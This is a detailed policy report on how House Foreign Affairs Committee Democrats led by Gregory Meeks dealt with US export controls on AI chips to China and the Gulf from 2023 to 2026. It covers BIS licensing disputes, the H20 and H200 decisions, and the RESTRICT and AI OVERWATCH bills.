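# House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats under Gregory Meeks on AI chip export policy

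## The committee and the Biden-era chip rules, 2023 to early 2025

Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2021 and 2022. After Republicans won the House, he became its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Much of the committee's work concerns diplomacy, foreign aid and arms sales, but it also writes the law on export controls, the rules on which American goods and technology may go abroad. Since 2022, some of the most disputed exports have been AI chips, the high-performance processors that train and run AI models. The American companies Nvidia and AMD are leading sellers of these chips.

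A ranking member can do fairly little alone. The chairman, who comes from the majority party, calls the hearings and decides which bills reach a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The ranking member makes an opening statement, questions witnesses, offers amendments, cosponsors bills and writes letters to the administration. He can also request information on export licensing, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) requires the Commerce Department to give to the responsible committees of Congress. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, records that Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power in December 2025 to demand information on planned sales of advanced AI chips to China. The whole committee must approve making such information public.

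Meeks and other House Democrats do not speak for one another on this subject. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, who appears often in the chip debate, was in these years the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a separate committee that investigates China policy but cannot write legislation.

### How a license decision works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), led by Alan Estevez under President Biden, applies ECRA. To ship a controlled item, a company needs an export license, which is government permission to send that item to a named buyer. BIS reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The departments rarely end up in open dispute. Estevez told the committee in February 2023 that only 1.1 percent of discussions over licenses and listings go up to assistant secretaries for a ruling (House Foreign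 Affairs Committee, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression*, transcript, 2023).

Each rule sets the standard for reviewing license applications. Agencies normally reject applications under a "presumption of denial," normally approve them under a "presumption of approval," and otherwise judge case by case. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a risk. Exporters need a license to sell controlled items to listed entities, but a listing does not ban all sales. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was on the list, but a licensing policy from the first Trump administration still allowed it to buy items below a certain level of technology. Licensing can therefore be generous even when the rule is strict, and most of the committee's dispute with BIS in 2023 was about that difference.

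### The three rules

BIS announced the first chip rule on October 7, 2022. Roll Call's *US tightens controls on advanced chip exports to China* reported that it limited China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputer goods and equipment for making advanced chips. License applications for Chinese-owned chip factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for multinational companies' factories in China would be reviewed case by case. US nationals also needed a license to support certain advanced production there. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat on the committee, later asked Estevez how the government could control technology with both civilian and military uses. Estevez answered that BIS could not tell whether an advanced chip would go into a gaming system or military AI, "so we just stop it."

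A year later, on October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rule. The original rule restricted chips partly on the basis of interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, but designers could reduce that speed while keeping most of the computing power. According to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS dropped the bandwidth test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. Exporters of chips just below these thresholds had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a license. BIS exempted chips for consumer applications.

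The update also dealt with diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country that the rules forbid, often through a third country. Exporters now needed a license to sell controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever in the world the buyer took delivery. The presumption of denial now covered Macau and all 22 arms-embargoed countries. (Nvidia designed the H20, the chip at issue in the disputes of 2025, to fit within the US limits on China.)

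The third rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, reached well beyond China. It set country-specific caps on exports of advanced chips and created a licensing regime, both to begin taking effect within 120 days, according to CCIA (2025), a trade association of computer and communications companies that objected to the rule's content and haste. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the rule would keep the most advanced AI technology from adversaries while letting partner countries share in its benefits (Stoddart, 2025, *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*).

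### Meeks, McCaul and the licensing figures

Meeks left little on record about the rules. He was still chairman when the first one came out in October 2022, but an archived list of House Foreign Affairs Committee press releases from January to early November of that year contains none about it. His release of October 7, the day the rule was announced, concerned his return from a parliamentary meeting in Jakarta. No statement by him on the October 2023 update or the diffusion rule has turned up. The lack of statements is weak evidence about his opinion, since members let many regulations pass without comment, but it means he cannot be quoted as a supporter of any of the three rules. Val Demings of Florida, the Democrat whom Roll Call quoted praising the 2022 rule, sat on other committees.

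Meeks did defend, in some detail, the way BIS handled licenses against criticism from Republicans, above all Michael McCaul of Texas, who chaired the committee in 2023 and 2024. McCaul accepted the aim of the chip rules. In October 2022 he called them a step in the right direction, provided BIS enforced them to the strictest standard, and he soon asked for licensing data to test whether it did, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules* shows. He went further as chairman. In his January 2023 letter, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), he accused the bureau of "dereliction" in basic transparency and announced a 90-day review, partly to decide whether the Commerce Department should keep running export controls.

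The two men argued over this on February 28, 2023, at the first hearing of the new Congress. McCaul accused BIS of "mindlessly" approving sensitive sales. He said that in one six-month period it had approved licenses worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, though both were on the Entity List. In the first quarter of 2022, he said, the bureau had denied only 8 percent of applications to sell to Chinese companies on the list and had approved more than $23 billion worth.

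Meeks answered that such totals did not describe the underlying transactions, and that inferring problem sales from them was "both wrong and I believe disingenuous." He said approvals will always outnumber denials because BIS publishes its rules, so companies seldom apply for a license they expect the government to refuse. He also saw a benefit in the system, since the government can learn from applications what is legally going to listed companies. Meeks did not block McCaul's request for the committee's consent to publish the aggregate data, but he warned that the figures could mislead without context and said Democrats had asked BIS for an explanatory document to go with them.

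Estevez's statistical point is sound, but if companies screen themselves before applying, a high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviews were either lax or careful. His point also doesn't rebut the dollar totals. He addressed those more directly, saying that Huawei's licenses followed the policy he had inherited and that SMIC had since come under the stricter October 2022 rule. He said BIS was reassessing both.

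Other Republicans challenged the bureau on different points. Young Kim of California read out the committee's count of new Entity List entries: 114 in 2019, 147 in 2020, 85 in 2021 and 68 in 2022. Estevez said he saw no decline. But he put the number of Chinese parties added since Biden took office at 160, which is close to the sum of Kim's figures for 2021 and 2022. If both were counting Chinese parties, the figures support Kim's point that listings had slowed. Andy Barr of Kentucky asked how many licenses had gone to companies on the Pentagon's or the Treasury's lists of Chinese military firms, and Estevez did not have the answer with him.

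The parties disagreed more clearly about funding. Meeks told McCaul at the hearing that BIS might need more resources for the work Congress was giving it, and suggested that they work on this together. When Raimondo asked for more funds later in 2023, McCaul and two other Republicans, Mike Gallagher and Elise Stefanik, refused to discuss it until Commerce changed its approach. Their statement, *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul Call on Commerce to Strengthen Export Controls* (House Select Committee on the CCP), said that cutting off SMIC or revoking Huawei's licenses depended on "political will" rather than money.

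Witnesses at a subcommittee hearing in May 2023 split along similar lines. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023), Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, thought a different approach to license applications mattered more than resources. Another witness complained that the rules had become too convoluted for exporters to follow. *Biden's China Bans*, by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, quotes the charge that BIS took "a business-first view of applications" and in 2022 approved 91 percent of applications to export controlled, militarily useful technology to China. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican who became the full committee's chairman in 2025, also wanted wider controls. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*, he suggested ending the exception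 for fundamental research where countries of concern are involved, so that universities would need a BIS license even for work they meant to publish.

### What other committee Democrats said

Greg Stanton of Arizona, whose state was gaining large chip factories, gave the clearest praise for a chip rule of any committee Democrat. At the February 2023 hearing he called the October 2022 controls "a very important step" and asked which other countries would impose the same controls. Kathy Manning of North Carolina wanted details of the export-control agreements with Japan and the Netherlands, which Estevez would discuss only in a closed session.

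This interest in allies matched Meeks's opening statement, in which he argued, about China policy in general, that unilateral steps work less well and alienate partners. Sara Jacobs of California asked what the United States was competing for and cautioned against reinforcing Beijing's claim that Washington simply wanted to weaken China. None of these members asked for looser chip controls. Meeks asked about Chinese arms to Russia, economic coercion and Hong Kong, but not about chips.

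SMIC's progress made BIS harder to defend. In February 2023 Estevez had assured Amata Coleman Radewagen, a Republican, that under the restrictions SMIC could not make chips below 14 nanometers (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). By the time he returned to the committee on March 21, 2024, with Jose Fernandez of the State Department, SMIC was producing 7-nanometer chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Countering China on the World Stage*, 2024, announced the hearing). Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024) reported Estevez's statement that the company had "potentially" broken US export law by making them with American equipment. He would not say whether BIS was investigating. SMIC had obtained the equipment before the 2023 update, so the case points to a gap in the earlier rules at least as much as to careless licensing.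 McCaul saw it as further evidence that the system needed reform.

### The ENFORCE Act vote

Meeks and McCaul legislated together despite the dispute over licensing. In November 2023 they introduced H.R. 6349, a bill on American investment in Chinese technology. In May 2024 they were on the same side again, on AI.

McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act (Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports) on May 8, 2024. The bill concerned AI models, the software that AI chips train and run. It would have made it easier for the president to limit their export to foreign adversaries, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs*. LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists four Democratic cosponsors: Meeks, Brad Sherman of California and Susan Wild of Pennsylvania from the committee, and Krishnamoorthi from outside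 it.

The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on May 22 and celebrated the result in *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The published tallies do not list names, so it is unclear who cast the three votes against, and Meeks's own vote can only be inferred from his cosponsorship. The committee had 27 Republicans and 24 Democrats when that Congress began. If the balance was about the same in May 2024, at least 16 of the 43 votes in favor came from Democrats.

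The bill was a mild test of agreement between the parties because it would have given the executive branch a new power without requiring it to refuse any exports. Democrats who trusted the Biden administration could vote for it as easily as Republicans who wanted tougher controls. It did not become law.

### Reactions to the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule produced no such common position, and the favorable Democratic statements came from outside the committee. On January 2, 2025, before the rule was out, Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the select committee, wrote to Raimondo. They backed the framework and urged her to add strict limits on business with companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Express Support and Call For Redlines* (2025). On January 15, the Office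 of Sen. Andy Kim's *Senator Kim Statement on Biden Administration Interim Rule* (2025) commended the rule for balancing national security and innovation. Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, had been a member of the Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023 but was a senator by then.

Despite Moolenaar's support for the rule, the Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker asked the new Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in April 2025 to withdraw it before companies had to comply on May 15. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Sen. Roger Wicker, 2025) called the rule "overly obstructive" and asked for an alternative that would encourage American companies. The senators thought the rule held back American business abroad, whereas McCaul had faulted BIS for letting too much through to China. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

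## Letters and hearings against the Trump administration's chip sales

In April 2025 the second Trump administration tightened chip controls on China by blocking exports of the H20, a chip whose memory bandwidth makes it useful for running AI on a large scale, as David Feith of the Hudson Institute told the Senate in 2026. It allowed the exports again in July 2025. Between the two decisions, Meeks asked the new head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, whether the administration was setting controls to protect national security or to have something to trade with Beijing. Committee Democrats kept returning to that question for the next year.

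### The H20 and the trade talks

Kessler testified on June 12, 2025, before the South and Central Asia Subcommittee, which oversees BIS. He was defending a $303 million budget request, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Meeks asked whether he had approved any controls to give the administration leverage in the trade negotiations. Kessler said he had not, and that BIS based its controls on "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests."

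A month later, Lutnick told a reporter that the administration had put the H20 chips "in the trade deals with the magnets," a reference to talks over Chinese rare earths, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in Geneva and London. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi quoted both men in a July 27 letter to Lutnick and said the remarks contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

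The evidence only partly supports that charge. Kessler had explained why BIS imposes controls, while Lutnick was explaining why the administration had lifted one, so both could have been telling the truth. Bessent's remark is harder to reconcile with the testimony, but it doesn't establish whether BIS restricted the H20 to gain leverage or negotiators only later used the restriction that way.

The two Democrats also made a larger argument that did not depend on discrediting Kessler. ECRA makes it US policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They reasoned that if the H20 was dangerous in April, the administration was now selling China a dangerous chip, and if it was not, the administration had restricted a major American company to gain an advantage in tariff talks. Bessent's defense was that Huawei and other Chinese firms already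 had an equivalent chip. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi answered that in that case the administration had misled Congress in either April or July. They did not consider that officials might have revised their view of Chinese chips between the two.

They also warned that allies would be less willing to adopt export controls if Washington bargained with its own. The New York Times had reported that Trump settled the matter by the end of an hourlong meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the letter said this "would indicate" that he had not consulted his cabinet. The press release, Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025), dropped the qualification and attributed the claim to the newspaper.

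### The revenue share and the Gulf sales

In August 2025 the White House confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China. Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the select committee, said there were questions about the legal basis, according to Axios' *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025).

Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, the ranking member of the South and Central Asia Subcommittee, pursued the matter furthest among committee Democrats. She argued that ECRA bans charging for an export license so that companies cannot buy approval. In November she and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to make the government return any such fee. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation* (2025) describes the bill as a way to enforce an existing legal ban.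 She told a subcommittee hearing on November 20 that no Republican on the committee had signed on.

At the same hearing, Kamlager-Dove criticized the chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. She said Trump had rescinded the AI diffusion rule on the day he arrived in the Middle East to announce the sales, before any security agreements were in place (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Ranking Member Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks at South and Central Asia Subcommittee*, 2025). She also objected to a newly approved sale of 35,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, because nobody outside the administration knew the sale's security and reporting terms.

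Her most serious allegation was that a reported $2 billion Emirati investment, which had benefited a crypto company connected to the president or his advisers, was an apparent exchange for the chips. In February 2026, she and Meeks demanded an investigation into a deal involving the Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial. The press had reported that an Abu Dhabi royal bought 49 percent of the company not long before Trump approved the export of 500,000 advanced chips to the Emirates. The timing is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that Trump gave the approval in return for the purchase.

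### The H200 decision and the demand for license files

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. Hours later, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 there. He said the sales would go to "approved customers," under conditions that protected national security, and that the United States would receive 25 percent, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses warn Congress against AI chip sales to China*.

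Meeks called the decision "a unilateral concession to China" that would speed up its AI industry. He also said it "reeks of corruption," because Huang had lobbied for it for months and, by Meeks's account, got it despite objections from Trump's own security team. The IANS article *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* included his statement and similar ones from Krishnamoorthi and a group of Democratic senators.

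Two weeks later, on December 22, Meeks used his power as ranking member to request license applications from the Commerce Department, which requires neither a committee vote nor the chairman's consent. Under ECRA's confidentiality provision, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, the department must withhold these applications from the public unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, but it cannot withhold them from Congress. Before publishing confidential material, the full committee must determine that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest."

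Senator Warren could make the same demand as ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls in that chamber. According to Meeks's office, the law covers license applications, approvals, the conditions attached to them and the evidence behind each decision. Meeks and Warren wanted all the information on the H200 decision by January 12, 2026, and a briefing from Kessler before BIS approved any license. The statute requires the information to be handed over, but the lawmakers added the deadline and the briefing themselves. The provision sets no time limit and does not let a ranking member delay a license.

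They also criticized Kessler for approving tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia a month earlier. They objected to the two countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

### The letter with Amo

On January 12, Meeks and Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, the committee's vice ranking member, sent Lutnick the Democrats' fullest statement of their case (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, 2026). They wrote that the H200 has six times the processing power of the chips that US rules then allowed China to buy. According to projections they cited, China could not make an equivalent chip until 2028. They argued that selling the H200 to China would give up a lead of more than two years in a technology with both civilian and military uses.

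The Democrats cited the administration's own Justice Department on the chips' military uses. In announcing the smuggling case, the department had called them "integral to modern military applications." The Democrats also cited the case as proof that diversion was already a problem, along with an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024.

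The smuggling evidence is real but imprecise. The upper end of that estimate is many times the lower. Amo and Meeks wrote that the network had exported at least $160 million worth of chips, but Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* gives the same sum for chips that were either exported or meant for export. The case also shows that chips reached China illegally during a ban, which does not by itself show that licensed buyers would pass them on. The 2028 date is a forecast.

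In the letter, Amo and Meeks called the 25 percent payment "likely illegal" under ECRA's ban on license fees and said it gave the government a reason to approve more chips than security would justify. They asked Lutnick to tell them by January 27 what analysis the decision was based on, whether Commerce had consulted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whether he agreed with the Justice Department about the chips' military value, how he would keep the chips from the Chinese military, and how the government could lawfully collect its share. Unlike the December letter, this one did not invoke the right to see license files.

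### The January rule

BIS answered some of these questions indirectly the next day, when it announced new licensing terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits: a total processing performance of 21,000, which is the government's measure of computing power, and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both. To qualify for the new review, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

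- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- The computing power shipped to China and Macau in a given product may not exceed half of what American customers have received in that product since its launch.
- The chips must not go to military, military-intelligence or weapons users, and such users must not have remote access to them.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its customers, and the exporter must describe the site's physical security and list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
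- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment on American soil.

Chinese companies still faced a presumption of denial if they wanted the chips for data centers outside China.

These conditions are detailed, but some are easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, and Nvidia's sales records can show whether the company has kept to the 50 percent cap. The military conditions are much harder to check because the exporter has to rely largely on what the Chinese buyer discloses about its customers. BIS said it would "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. The new rule assumes that the bureau can often tell where an advanced chip will end up, although Estevez defended the original controls in 2023 on the ground that it could not.

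The rule text does not mention the 25 percent. Trump imposed it in a January 14 proclamation, as a tariff on advanced chips passing through the United States for re-export, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. The tariff applies to the sales to China because every shipment has to come to the United States for testing. It is formally an import duty rather than a license fee, so the objection Amo and Meeks raised two days earlier no longer fits exactly. Their point about incentives still holds, because the government earns more when it approves more sales.

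### The hearing of January 14

The committee had already scheduled a hearing on AI competition with China for January 14, the day after BIS announced the rule. Meeks said the administration had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China" and was "ceding our advantage." He doubted that it would "pick the right customers from the start," quite apart from smuggling. Sherman asked whether the country would sell China F-35 fighters for a 15 percent cut, as Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns in* reported. (His figure was the one for the H20.)

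Mast shared much of the Democrats' alarm. In his opening remarks, reproduced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms* (2026), he said that because AI helps to improve AI, a country that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. If Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" to the Chinese Communist Party, he said, China would probably overtake the United States. But he defended the rule, several times answering Democrats that under its terms BIS would approve no chips for a military end user, and that it had "very specific controls" against remote access.

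Mast described the text correctly, but his Democratic colleagues disputed whether anyone could enforce it. Jim Costa of California said the ban on military use "rings hollow" given Beijing's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy, a policy of breaking down the barriers between commercial and military technology. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, testified that the ban would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce." Jon Finer, who had held a similar post under Biden, shared that doubt and worried about a precedent for selling even better chips. Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga said he appreciated the rule but would watch whether BIS enforced it. By June, in remarks posted by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026), Mast himself said he assumed any American chips sold to Chinese companies would also serve the Chinese military.

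The administration defended the sales elsewhere. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," and Trump promised benefits for jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, as JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts. On the day of Mast's hearing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the H200 was a "suboptimal chip," that China would not get Blackwell or its successor, and that the cap would limit volumes. When a Democrat raised nuclear weapons design, he replied that the Chinese "already have access to chips that can work on all these."

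That reply has some force against the claim that the H200 would give China's military an ability it lacks altogether, but less against the claim that more and faster chips would let it do more. On the second point, the administration's own language helped the Democrats. Another witness, the conservative economist Oren Cass, opened by telling the committee that denying adversaries advanced AI computing was a matter of national security, then admitted that he had copied the sentence from the Trump administration.

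Some Republicans also argued that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records both this view and the opposing one, that sales fill gaps in China's supply while Beijing pursues self-reliance anyway. The first news from China did not fit either prediction very well. Reuters reported that day that Chinese customs had told agents not to let the H200 in, and that officials had warned companies to buy it only when necessary.

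### The first license and the paused measures

Nvidia disclosed on February 25, 2026, that the administration had approved a first sale. Commerce then gave Meeks and Warren the information they had requested on that license, nearly two months after their deadline and after BIS had granted it. In a March statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, the two said they were "now more concerned than ever" and called for bipartisan legislation. ECRA kept the details confidential, so they could not say what had worried them, and outsiders could not judge whether the file justified their reaction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that Mast had used his own authority under ECRA to release AI chip license data, which did not become public until that November.

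The complaint about trade leverage also spread beyond chips. On February 12, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several technology security measures against China ahead of an April meeting between the two presidents, including limits on US sales by the router maker TP-Link, on China Unicom and China Mobile, and on Chinese electric trucks. Meeks and Kamlager-Dove wrote to Lutnick on February 23, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Kamlager-Dove Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers* (2026). They asked which measures he had paused, on whose orders and for how long, and whether anyone had assessed the security consequences. They also asked whether BIS leaders had told staff to ignore China and work on other countries.

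Kamlager-Dove connected this to enforcement at a subcommittee hearing the next day. She welcomed a 23 percent budget increase for BIS but said that imposing controls for leverage and then withdrawing them wastes investigators' time. She also said that BIS had stopped its regular training sessions for exporters, canceled its annual conference on the rules and gutted the office that works with foreign governments (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks at Foreign Affairs South & Central Asia*, 2026). She doubted that allies would take the threat of Chinese AI seriously while Washington was selling China the chips.

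### Kessler's return in July 2026

Kessler returned to the full committee on July 14 to request an increase in the BIS enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and in its positions from 299 to 669. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told members that the unit's resources were "spread too thin" and that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In 2023, Meeks had suggested that BIS might need more resources, but leading Republicans had refused to discuss it. Now a Republican administration was asking for more, and its statement that the unit was overstretched gave some support to the Democrats' doubts about enforcing the H200 conditions.

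Kessler's prepared text did not mention the H200. Under questioning, he confirmed that the chips had begun to reach China, in what he called "very few shipments" compared with the licenses BIS had granted. Legis1, a congressional news service, valued those licenses at roughly $10 billion. Kessler said BIS had screened the buyers, refused some orders and made inspections a condition of sale, but did not say whether any inspection had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of the sales.

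By July, neither the large transfer of computing power that Democrats feared nor large gains for American industry had happened. Reports about the buyers were more awkward for the administration, because they bear on Meeks's doubt in January about which customers it would choose. Reuters named the telecommunications company ZTE among the approved buyers. FDD noted that Beijing had reportedly let Alibaba buy H200s, and that the Pentagon had identified Alibaba as a Chinese military company in June. Neither report shows that the Chinese military obtained any of the chips.

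*US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*, by Wang and LaMattina, reports that Meeks said BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had found the month before that the administration was holding back listings of the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 others, and its sources said the aim was to avoid tension with Beijing. If the sources were right, this is better evidence for the Democrats' complaint about trade leverage than the dispute over Kessler's 2025 testimony. Republicans were critical too. Huizenga pressed Kessler over BIS guidance of May 31 that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through loopholes, and Young Kim asked about front companies that order chips from foreign manufacturers for Chinese firms.

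Kamlager-Dove asked about the Emirates, which BIS had moved four days earlier from a group of countries that raise proliferation concerns to the group of most trusted partners. She asked whether Kessler or Lutnick had discussed the country's export status with World Liberty Financial or the Trump family. Kessler said he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick. On August 19, she and Meeks sent Lutnick a letter asking him the same question and requesting records of how the departments had reached the decision, including any dissents (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests Surrounding UAE*, 2026).

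## The bills: where Democrats and Republicans agreed and split

On December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Meeks and Mast each introduced a bill to add a section on AI chips to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Meeks's bill would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Mast's would give Congress 30 days to block each license. By January, most committee members of both parties were backing a version of Mast's bill that included a different ban from the one Meeks had proposed.

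### The Meeks bill

The Meeks bill, formally the *RESTRICT Act* (2025), takes its definition of an advanced chip from BIS. The definition covers any chip or computer that was in the bureau's control categories for advanced computing on January 1, 2025, along with anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar," provided the maker designed or marketed it for data centers. That date fell in the last weeks of the Biden administration, so the Trump administration could not exempt a chip by reclassifying it. BIS could revise the definition after two years if it consulted Congress and the change did not harm national security.

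Under the bill, BIS "shall deny" a license to any company whose main location, headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern. The bill applies that term to Hong Kong, Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, including China. It has no waiver, gives Congress no role in individual cases and would expire after five years.

For a wider group of countries, which at the start of 2025 included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the bill requires a license but does not require BIS to deny it. An approved American company could send chips to most of these countries without a license if it kept ownership and control of the chips. To be approved, the company would have to meet standards for security, customer screening and annual audits, and owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of it. An American cloud company could therefore run a data center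 in Abu Dhabi fairly easily, but an Emirati buyer would still need a license. The bill uses the country list as of January 2025, so that requirement would have remained even after BIS moved the Emirates to the most trusted group in July 2026.

Thirteen Democrats, most of them from the committee, joined Meeks in introducing the bill. AIP's *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies (RESTRICT) Act* lists 15 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. The bill never received a markup, and PolicySoup's *RESTRICT Act* still showed it in committee in September 2026.

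### The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced

Mast introduced his bill with six other Republicans. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) includes the BIS control categories too, but adds numerical thresholds. A data center chip is covered if it meets any one of these:

- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more
- a total processing performance of 2,400 or more and a performance density of at least 1.6
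- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 3.2
- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or a combined total of 1,700.

The bandwidth test matters for the H20. Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that Mast's bill would cover any processor at least as capable as the H20. The Meeks bill probably would not cover the H20, since Nvidia had designed it to stay outside the categories Meeks borrowed. BIS could still find it "substantially similar" to a covered chip. Mast's bill therefore covered more chips, though Meeks's treated covered chips more strictly.

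Mast's bill covers six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. BIS would have to send any license application for a company from one of these countries to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees at least 30 days before approving it, along with the quantity, the buyer and the license conditions. It would also have to certify that the buyer would not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, that American customers would still have enough chips, and that the United States would keep its lead in installed computing power.

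Congress could then stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution. Mast compared this to the review of foreign arms sales that Congress has carried out since 1976 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025)). A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so a president who wanted a sale could usually let it proceed.

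Two other provisions would have a more immediate effect. The bill would cancel every existing license for covered chips to the six countries, and BIS would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the pause would depend on how soon the administration submitted it.

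### An H200 sale and a Blackwell sale

The committee amended Mast's bill in January to create a second, "restricted" tier of chips that BIS could not license. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a later text that Mast submitted in June, includes both tiers.

Under the January 2026 BIS rule, the bureau can approve a Chinese cloud company's order for H200s if the exporter meets the rule's conditions. The Meeks bill would require BIS to refuse the sale. The amended AI OVERWATCH Act would also require BIS to refuse it, within one business day, because Congress has not yet received the strategy. Once Congress has it, BIS could approve the sale if it makes its certifications and waits 30 days (60 for applications sent to Congress between July 10 and September 7), and if Congress does not enact a resolution against the sale.

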